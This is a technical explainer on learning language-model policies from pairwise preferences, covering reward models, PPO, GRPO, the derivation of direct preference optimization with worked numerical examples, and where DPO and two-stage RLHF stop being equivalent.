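# Learning a policy directly from pairwise preferences, including preferences that change over time or differ between people

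## Pairwise preferences and the two-stage method

Preference learning adjusts a language model using judgements that one answer is better than another. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing text but not especially good at answering questions. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train it further, first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers.

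The established way to learn from pairwise preferences has two stages. First, a separate model is trained to score answers, and then the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the preferences without a separate scoring model. Both approaches usually assume that all the judgements reflect one fixed scale of quality, which is a strong assumption because people disagree with one another and change their minds.

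Preference training is now one step among several. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. He associates it mostly with style and with qualities that are hard to quantify.

### Comparing and scoring

Preferences are most useful where nobody can write down what a correct answer is. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. No program can check the answer, but most readers will have a view. Judging is also easier than writing, so people can often pick the better of two answers well before they could write it themselves.

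This explains why developers ask for judgements as well as example answers. Annotators could give each answer a mark out of five, but the usual objection is that they use the scale differently. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, warn that experts may give inconsistent scores to similar outputs, and that a model fitted to the absolute numbers then performs poorly. Comparisons remove part of the problem, because two annotators can prefer the same answer even if one always gives marks a point higher than the other.

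*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) found that scoring items and comparing them in pairs differ only by a constant factor in the error of estimating the items' hidden quality, even though a numerical score seems to carry more information than a choice between two items, which gives at most one bit. Under either method, the error grows with the number of items and shrinks with the number of observations at the same rate, so the better choice depends on how noisy a single comparison is relative to a single score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) recommends collecting a few samples each way and estimating the noise before choosing.

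Whether people compare items or score them also affects the preferences they report. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses data from six experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with between 388 and 1,000 responses each. Some workers compared items directly and others scored them. The paper converts the scores into comparisons and tests whether the two sets follow the same distribution. The evidence of a difference was stronger in more subjective tasks, such as judging search results and taglines. The tests don't show which format is closer to what people really think.

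Most developers train language models on comparisons and use ratings as a supplement, but the case for comparisons is less settled than this practice suggests. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that there was little evidence that either comparison-based or rating-based scoring models were better when the data were properly matched, mainly because existing datasets held only one kind of label.

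### What a preference dataset contains

Each record contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). Developers typically sample two responses to the same prompt from the model they are training and show both to an annotator. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer one response. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Developers reduce these grades to a binary choice before training. If annotators rank four responses, the ranking gives six pairs.

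The preferred response is only better than the other one, and both may contain errors. Some pairs are made without human judgement. A developer can automatically pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or use another language model as the annotator. Human labels are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as small.

The three-part record leaves out how strong the preference was, who held it, and when.

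### The policy and its starting point

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written $\pi$. For each prompt $x$, it gives a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers with the whole text $y$. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

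Supervised fine-tuning comes before any preference training. The model is trained to reproduce example responses to prompts, using the same next-token loss as in its original training, and learns the question-and-answer format this way. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later training should keep the model close to it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT used, followed this order with roughly 10,000 example responses, 33,000 prompts for the scoring model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

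### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that the first of two items wins to its share of their combined strength. Writing the strength of a response as $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is its reward, gives

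$$
p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.
$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, annotators prefer the first with probability 0.5. If the first response's reward is higher by 2, its strength is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the other's, and annotators prefer it with probability $7.4/8.4 \approx 0.88$.

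The assumption restricts which preferences the model can represent. If A is ahead of B by 2 and B is ahead of C by 2, then A must be ahead of C by 4, and annotators must prefer A to C 98 per cent of the time. The model cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The 0.88 is also ambiguous, because the formula does not distinguish one person who wavers from a hundred people of whom 88 always choose the first response and 12 always choose the second.

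### Stage one: fitting a reward model

Two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) begins by training a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers normally build it from a language model, often the fine-tuned one. They read off the network's internal representation at the last token and add a small linear layer that converts it to a score. Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, which amounts to minimising

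$$
\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],
$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference dataset. A pair that the reward model ranks as the annotator did, with a gap of 2, contributes a loss of 0.13. The same gap in the wrong direction contributes 2.13. The loss is ordinary classification, and the developer needs no new text from the policy to compute it.

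Only the difference between two rewards appears in the formula. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict exactly the same labels as rewards of 103 and 101, so no amount of data can tell them apart. In the setting of Shah and colleagues, where all the items belong to one pool, this leaves a single free constant, which they remove by requiring the qualities to sum to zero. They also need every item to connect to every other through some chain of comparisons. Language-model data do not meet that condition across prompts, because annotators compare two answers to the same question and never an answer about cooking with an answer about tax. Each prompt therefore has a free constant of its own. Rafailov and colleagues put this as an equivalence: two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ imply the same preferences whenever

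$$
r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)
$$

for some function $f$ of the prompt alone.

A trained reward model returns a number for every prompt, but the labels determine only the gaps between responses to the same prompt. The overall level for a prompt comes from the network's initial weights and from whatever the network shares between prompts. So a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is not evidence that the first answer is better. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, which makes the next stage less noisy.

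### Stage two: optimising the policy

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The aim is to find the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].
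$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy receives a penalty of about 0.3 units of reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, the reference policy.

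The penalty is needed because the reward model approximates human judgement reliably only for text like the text it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards unusual responses that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The free constant from the first stage doesn't affect which policy is best, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward for a prompt changes the objective by the same amount for every policy.

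Developers cannot maximise this objective by backpropagating through the reward model to the policy, because the text between them consists of discrete tokens. They use reinforcement learning instead, and the standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio above. Another network, the value model, predicts the remaining reward at every token. The advantage, $A$, is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

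PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. The algorithm maximises the average of

$$
\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),
$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a well-rewarded token has become 20 per cent more likely, the expression goes flat and that token stops pushing on the parameters. This limit and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. The clipping compares the policy with its own state a few steps earlier, and the KL penalty compares it with a reference policy that never changes.

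### What the stages cost

The second stage is much the heavier, as the list of networks in Xiao and Zhu makes plain.

| Step | Models in memory | Sampling | Main things to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | Learning rate, choice of examples |
| Reward model | Reward model | Responses for labelling, before training starts | Learning rate; usually a single pass over the data |
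| PPO | Policy, reference policy, reward model, value model | New responses for every batch | $\beta$, $\varepsilon$, updates per batch, learning rates, weight of the value model's loss |

If all four networks in the last row have 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone take 56 gigabytes. Training the policy and the value model takes a good deal more memory. Generating text during training is also slow, and the effect of each setting depends on the others.

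Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, requires one fewer network because it doesn't use a value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Subtracting the average also cancels the arbitrary constant for the prompt. GRPO still requires the reward model and repeated sampling.

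### Earlier work

Methods that estimate a score first are older than language models. In the TAMER system, people rated a learning agent's actions one by one, and the agent learned a reward model from the ratings. Wilson and colleagues (2012) proposed learning from comparisons between stretches of behaviour instead. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, applied comparisons to deep neural networks and tested the method on Atari games, among other tasks. People watched two short segments of play and chose one. The method assumed that a hidden reward function had generated these choices, estimated that function, and trained the agent on it. To save labour, it asked people to compare the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019),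 this could reduce the feedback to as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions.

Some theoretical work learned policies without using scores. In the "dueling bandit" problem, a learner sees only which of two actions won, and the goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. But this work mostly assumed that labels arrive while the learner acts, whereas language-model developers usually have a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. Most preference-based reinforcement learning instead estimated a scoring function and then optimised a policy against it, and the first language-model work, from 2019 onwards, did the same.

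By early 2023 the two-stage method had worked in ChatGPT, but few groups outside the large companies could get it to work. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert recalls many groups struggling to reproduce the pipeline in the open, while most models described as "aligned" had received only supervised fine-tuning. Several methods published that year were designed to drop the separate scoring step and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO, which appeared in May, was the one that caught on.

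## Deriving a policy loss from preference probabilities

DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. PPO uses sampling to search for the policy that maximises this objective. But the maximising policy has an exact formula, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with an expression in terms of the policy. Developers can compute the resulting loss from a fixed set of pairs.

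### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose for now that the reward $r(x,y)$ of every response is known. Suppose also that $\beta > 0$, that the reference policy gives every response some probability, and that the sum $Z(x)$ below is finite. Then the policy that maximises the objective is

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).
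$$

Each new probability is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward, divided by the total of these products so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

The prompt stays fixed throughout the proof, so leave it out of the notation and write $\pi(y)$, $r(y)$ and $Z$. With the KL divergence written out, the objective is

$$
J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}
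= -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.
$$

The second form uses $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ to fold the reward into the logarithm. By definition, the denominator inside that logarithm equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Taking $Z$ outside gives

$$
J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, because $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, and therefore

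$$
-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y\big(\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big) = 0.
$$

The two sides are equal only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser. Any other policy has a lower objective value, by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

As an example, suppose the prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and let $\beta = 1$.

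| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | $Z = 2.793$ | 1.000 |

C goes from the least likely response to the most likely, although the policy still gives the worst response 18 per cent of the time. The average reward is 1.35 and the penalty is 0.32, for a net score of 1.03, which equals $\log Z$. The reference policy scores 0.70. At this $\beta$, a policy that always answers C scores 0.39, which is lower than the reference, because it earns the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$.

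The formula is older than DPO. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it classical and lists reinforcement learning methods from 2010 and 2018 that use the same step. It had seemed of little direct use for language models because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues point out that estimating the sum takes a lot of computation even with a trained reward model.

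### From the reward to the loss

Their way round the difficulty was to solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$
r(x,y) = a(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad a(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).
$$

The term $a(x,y)$ compares the response's probability under the best policy with its probability under the reference policy. In the example, it is $-1.027$ for A, $-0.027$ for B and $0.973$ for C. Adding $\log Z = 1.027$ to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

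The troublesome sum is still there, but now it is a constant added to the reward of every response to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences. Write $a_i$ for $a(x,y_i)$. Then $e^{r(x,y_i)} = Z(x)^{\beta}e^{a_i}$, and

$$
p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \frac{Z(x)^{\beta}e^{a_1}}{Z(x)^{\beta}e^{a_1}+Z(x)^{\beta}e^{a_2}} = \frac{e^{a_1}}{e^{a_1}+e^{a_2}} = \sigma(a_1-a_2).
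$$

The $Z(x)$ terms cancel. For C against A, the difference is $0.973-(-1.027) = 2$, so the predicted probability that C is preferred is $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, the same value we get by using the rewards directly.

The probability of a human choice now depends on two policies and no separate reward. The developer has one of them, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and wants the other. So the remaining step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trainable counterpart of $a(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the loss to minimise is

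$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],
$$

where the average runs over the records $(x,y_w,y_l)$ in the dataset. This is the reward-model loss from the two-stage method with $\hat r_\theta$ where $r_\phi$ used to be. No KL penalty appears as a separate term. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note, the constraint enters through the reference policy inside the log-ratios.

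### What the substitution can represent

Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing a free-standing reward with a log-ratio does not narrow what a model can learn, even though rewards can take any values while probabilities must be positive and sum to 1. Their proof builds on the equivalence from the previous section and puts two reward functions in the same class if they differ only by some $f(x)$.

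"Direct Preference Optimization" proves in two lemmas that all the reward functions in a class imply the same preference probabilities and have the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. It therefore doesn't matter which member of a class a method finds.

Theorem 1 states that if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$ for all prompts and responses and $\beta>0$, every class contains a reward function equal to $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any $r$ in the class. That term depends only on the prompt, so the result is in the same class, and by the rearranged formula above it equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

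Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ had log-ratio rewards that differed by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y\mid x)$ would equal $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response $y$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so $e^{f(x)/\beta}=1$ and $f(x)=0$.

In the example, the rewards $(0,1,2)$ and $(100,101,102)$ belong to the same class, and the member that a policy can express is $(-1.027,-0.027,0.973)$. This works because the rewards and the probabilities each have two free numbers. Adding a constant to all three rewards doesn't change the preferences, so only two numbers affect them, and the three probabilities have two free numbers because they must sum to 1. That requirement fixes the constant, which the labels could never determine.

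Rafailov and colleagues say that the method loses no generality, meaning that some probability distribution over responses can describe any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can. The theorem does not establish that real annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a particular neural network may be unable to produce the required distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the equivalence for a "tabular" policy class, which has a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt.

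### The reward model inside the policy

DPO has no separate scoring network, but the trained policy and the reference policy can be used together to score a response. The score is $\beta$ times the difference between the response's log-probability under the trained policy and under the reference policy. Lambert considers it a common misunderstanding that DPO trains without a reward model, and the DPO paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of an open-source training library, lists these scores among the metrics recorded during training, along with the share of pairs in which the annotator's preferred response scores higher.

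An implicit reward of zero means the policy gives the response the same probability as the reference policy, and a positive value means the response has become more likely. A separately trained reward model has no such natural zero. Implicit rewards still can't be used to compare quality across prompts. An excellent answer may have an implicit reward near zero if the reference policy already answers that question well, while a mediocre answer to a harder question may have a high one because the reference policy usually does worse.

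Conversely, any policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, as Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Substituting $r=\hat r_\theta$ into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels the reference probabilities and leaves $\pi_\theta$. This is why DPO needs no second stage. In two-stage RLHF, a developer can have a good reward model but a policy that is not yet the best one for it, so PPO has to improve the policy. In DPO, every update changes the reward and its best policy together. Yamashita and colleagues add that this does not maximise a fixed reward, since the implicit reward changes whenever the parameters do.

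The discarded term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value that the objective can reach on the prompt, which is 1.03 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as a value function, which PPO estimates with its value model to make its updates less noisy. DPO doesn't need this estimate because the term cancels.

So far a whole response has counted as a single action. But its log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the implicit reward is too. *From r to Q* (2024) derives the same DPO loss by treating each token as a separate action. In that derivation, the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, act as a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that will follow from choosing a given token.

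### The gradient

To see what training does with one pair, let $u = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, the margin by which the implicit reward favours the preferred response. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-(1-\sigma(u)) = -\sigma(-u)$. The reference policy is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u$. By the chain rule,

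$$
\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].
$$

The paper's appendix mistakenly swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ inside $\sigma$, so readers checking this against the paper should use the main text.

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ raises the probability of the preferred response, as ordinary fine-tuning on that response would, and the term with $y_l$ lowers the probability of the rejected response.

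The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ scales both the update that raises the probability of $y_w$ and the update that lowers the probability of $y_l$. It is 0.88 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by 2, and 0.12 when it ranks the pair correctly by 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, while pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence.

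The factor also prevents the model from degenerating into repetitive text. A log-probability can fall without limit, so a loss that simply raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ can keep improving forever by making rejected responses less likely. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on such a loss to summarise Reddit posts, and it produced little but the word "when" over and over.

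In the three-response example, suppose the policy has one adjustable logit per response and starts at the reference policy. All the implicit rewards are then zero, so the margin is zero, the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ and the factor is 0.5. If an annotator prefers C to A, one update with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.5 to the logit of C and subtracts 0.5 from that of A. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. The margin for C over A is now 1, and the factor for the next identical label falls to 0.27. B becomes slightly more likely, although the annotator never saw it, because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

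Labels also disagree. Suppose annotators prefer C to A with probability $p$, and let $u$ be the current margin for C. Labels for C push the margin up in proportion to $p(1-\sigma(u))$, and labels for A push it down in proportion to $(1-p)\sigma(u)$. The net push is proportional to $p-\sigma(u)$, which is zero exactly when the policy's predicted probability of choosing C equals the annotators' true rate. With $p=0.88$, this happens at a margin of about 2. Each label for A then pushes much harder than each label for C, but there are far more labels for C. If annotators always chose C, the pushes would never balance and the margin would keep growing.

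When the Bradley–Terry model holds, a single set of implicit rewards fits the preference probabilities of every pair at once. The final policy then doesn't depend on whether annotators compared C with A more often than C with B, provided there are enough labels and the comparisons link all the responses. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call this independence fragile because it relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

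### The training procedure

A DPO run goes as follows.

1. Collect the pairs. For each prompt, sample two responses from the fine-tuned model and record which one an annotator prefers, or take an existing preference dataset.
2. Choose the reference policy. This is normally the fine-tuned model that wrote the responses. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune another on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy assigns reasonable probability to text like that in the dataset.
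3. Make the policy a trainable copy of the reference policy, and freeze the reference policy.
4. Run the reference policy once over the dataset and store $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$ for every pair.
5. For each batch, run the policy on both responses in every pair. Add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out those of the prompt, to get $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$.
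6. Combine the four numbers for each pair into the loss, average over the batch, and update the policy's parameters by backpropagation.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6, watching the loss and the reward accuracy on held-out pairs.

Suppose the policy assigns log-probabilities of $-40$ to the preferred response and $-50$ to the rejected one, and the reference policy assigns $-42$ and $-49$. The log-ratios are 2 and $-1$, which differ by 3. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.55 and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.43.

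Step 4 is optional, and many implementations skip it and run both models on every batch. Lambert estimates that storing the reference values halves peak memory. Either way, the policy generates no text during training, and training doesn't require keeping a reward model or value model in memory.

The original DPO experiments used batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose from zero to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps. Lambert recalls that the field took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work, especially the surprisingly low learning rates. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, still recommends rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, lower than for supervised fine-tuning.

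### What beta does

$\beta$ sets how far the policy must move from the reference policy to represent a given preference. Here is the best policy in the example at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, with the rewards unchanged.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi^*$, $\beta=1$ | Implicit reward, $\beta=1$ | $\pi^*$, $\beta=5$ | Implicit reward, $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.179 | $-1.027$ | 0.429 | $-0.763$ |
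| B | 0.3 | 0.292 | $-0.027$ | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 0.256 | 1.237 |

At $\beta=5$ the policy stays close to the reference policy, and A is still the most likely response. But the implicit rewards are again 1 apart because the larger $\beta$ multiplies smaller log-ratios, so both policies predict the same human choices. A reward gap of 2 between C and A requires their log-ratios to differ by 2 when $\beta=1$ but only by 0.4 when $\beta=5$.

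Developers usually choose values of $\beta$ at the other end of the range. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for most tasks and 0.5 for summarising, and Thinking Machines also suggests starting at 0.1. In the example, $\beta=0.1$ would give C a probability of 0.9999. Annotators prefer C to B only 73 per cent of the time, but the best policy at this setting would almost never answer B. The required difference in log-ratios between C and A is now 20, which would multiply the odds of C against A by almost 500 million. For long responses, this requires only a small change to each token's probability. If the two responses together have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in C by about 10 per cent and lower that of each token in A by about 10 per cent.

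Yamashita and colleagues note that multiplying all the rewards and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so a value of $\beta$ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. The Bradley–Terry model fixes that scale, because a reward gap of 2 between two options always corresponds to an 88 per cent probability of preferring the one with the higher reward.

In principle, the dataset and $\beta$ together determine the policy that DPO converges to, and therefore how far it is from the reference policy. Lambert contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where some developers adjust the KL penalty during training. If a DPO run stops before it converges, the learning rate and the number of updates also affect the distance from the reference policy.

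### Full rankings

The derivation extends from pairs to rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of $K$ responses, then the best of those left, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. For a ranking $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K$, the factor $Z(x)^\beta$ again cancels from every choice, and the loss is

$$
-\log\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\exp\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)},
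$$

which is the DPO loss when $K=2$. In the example, the ranking C, B, A has probability $0.665\times0.731\approx0.49$. Fitting a ranking is different from fitting its pairs separately. If three responses have equal rewards, the chance that a given one beats both others is 1/3, but multiplying its two pairwise chances gives 1/4. Lambert says that developers use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one. Yamashita and colleagues recently adapted it to computer programs that pass different sets of tests, where some pairs have no clear winner. They add up the probabilities of all the rankings consistent with the comparisons that the tests do settle.

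## When direct training and two-stage RLHF stop being equivalent

DPO and two-stage RLHF are equivalent when they both end with the best policy for the reward behind the labels. The derivation guarantees this under four assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function.
- The policy class, meaning every distribution the network can produce with some setting of its parameters, contains the best policy.
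- The reference policy gives every relevant response some probability.
- There are enough labels to pin down how often annotators prefer one response to another.

A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the assumption about the reference policy holds in theory. But a probability of $10^{-80}$ is useless in practice, and how well the data cover the responses matters a good deal when comparing the two methods. The assumption of plentiful data is stronger than it looks, because many datasets have only one label per pair, which cannot distinguish an 88 per cent preference from a unanimous one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fewer labels are enough when rewards are further apart and when the comparisons link the responses well.

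If the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods give wrong results, but if the policy class is too small, DPO can give wrong results where two-stage RLHF would not.

### Preferences that no scores can represent

Let $\ell(y,y')$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, that is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of that choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds are a difference of rewards, $r(y)-r(y')$. Now take three responses and go round the triangle:

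$$
\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)+\big(r(y_2)-r(y_3)\big)+\big(r(y_3)-r(y_1)\big)=0.
$$

The reward differences around a cycle of comparisons sum to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. If the annotators' log-odds around that cycle do not also sum to zero, no set of rewards can reproduce them.

Cyclic preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.73, or log-odds of about 1. The three log-odds sum to about 3, but they would sum to 0 if each were a difference between two rewards. Pooling annotators with different tastes can produce cycles like this.

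Choices based on a perfectly consistent ranking can break the rule too. Suppose an annotator always knows that A is better than B and B is better than C, but clicks the wrong button 27 per cent of the time, however different the two answers are. The annotator then chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.73 each. The log-odds round the triangle sum to $1+1-1=1$, but the Bradley–Terry model requires a sum of 0. To fit the model, the annotator would have to choose A over C 88 per cent of the time.

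Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a measure of how badly the preferences violate the model. For three responses to a prompt $x$, the curl is the sum round the triangle,

$$
\mathrm{curl}(x;y_1,y_2,y_3)=\ell(x,y_1,y_2)+\ell(x,y_2,y_3)+\ell(x,y_3,y_1),
$$

and the triangle-curl is its average square, $\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{curl}(x;y_1,y_2,y_3)^2\big]$, over prompts and over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the responses in the dataset. Squaring is necessary because going round the triangle the other way changes the sign.

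The triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. We have just seen that Bradley–Terry preferences have zero curl. For the converse, we fix any response $y_0$ and define $r(y)=\ell(y,y_0)$. If the curl of $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ is zero, then $\ell(y,y')=\ell(y,y_0)-\ell(y',y_0)=r(y)-r(y')$, which is the Bradley–Terry form.

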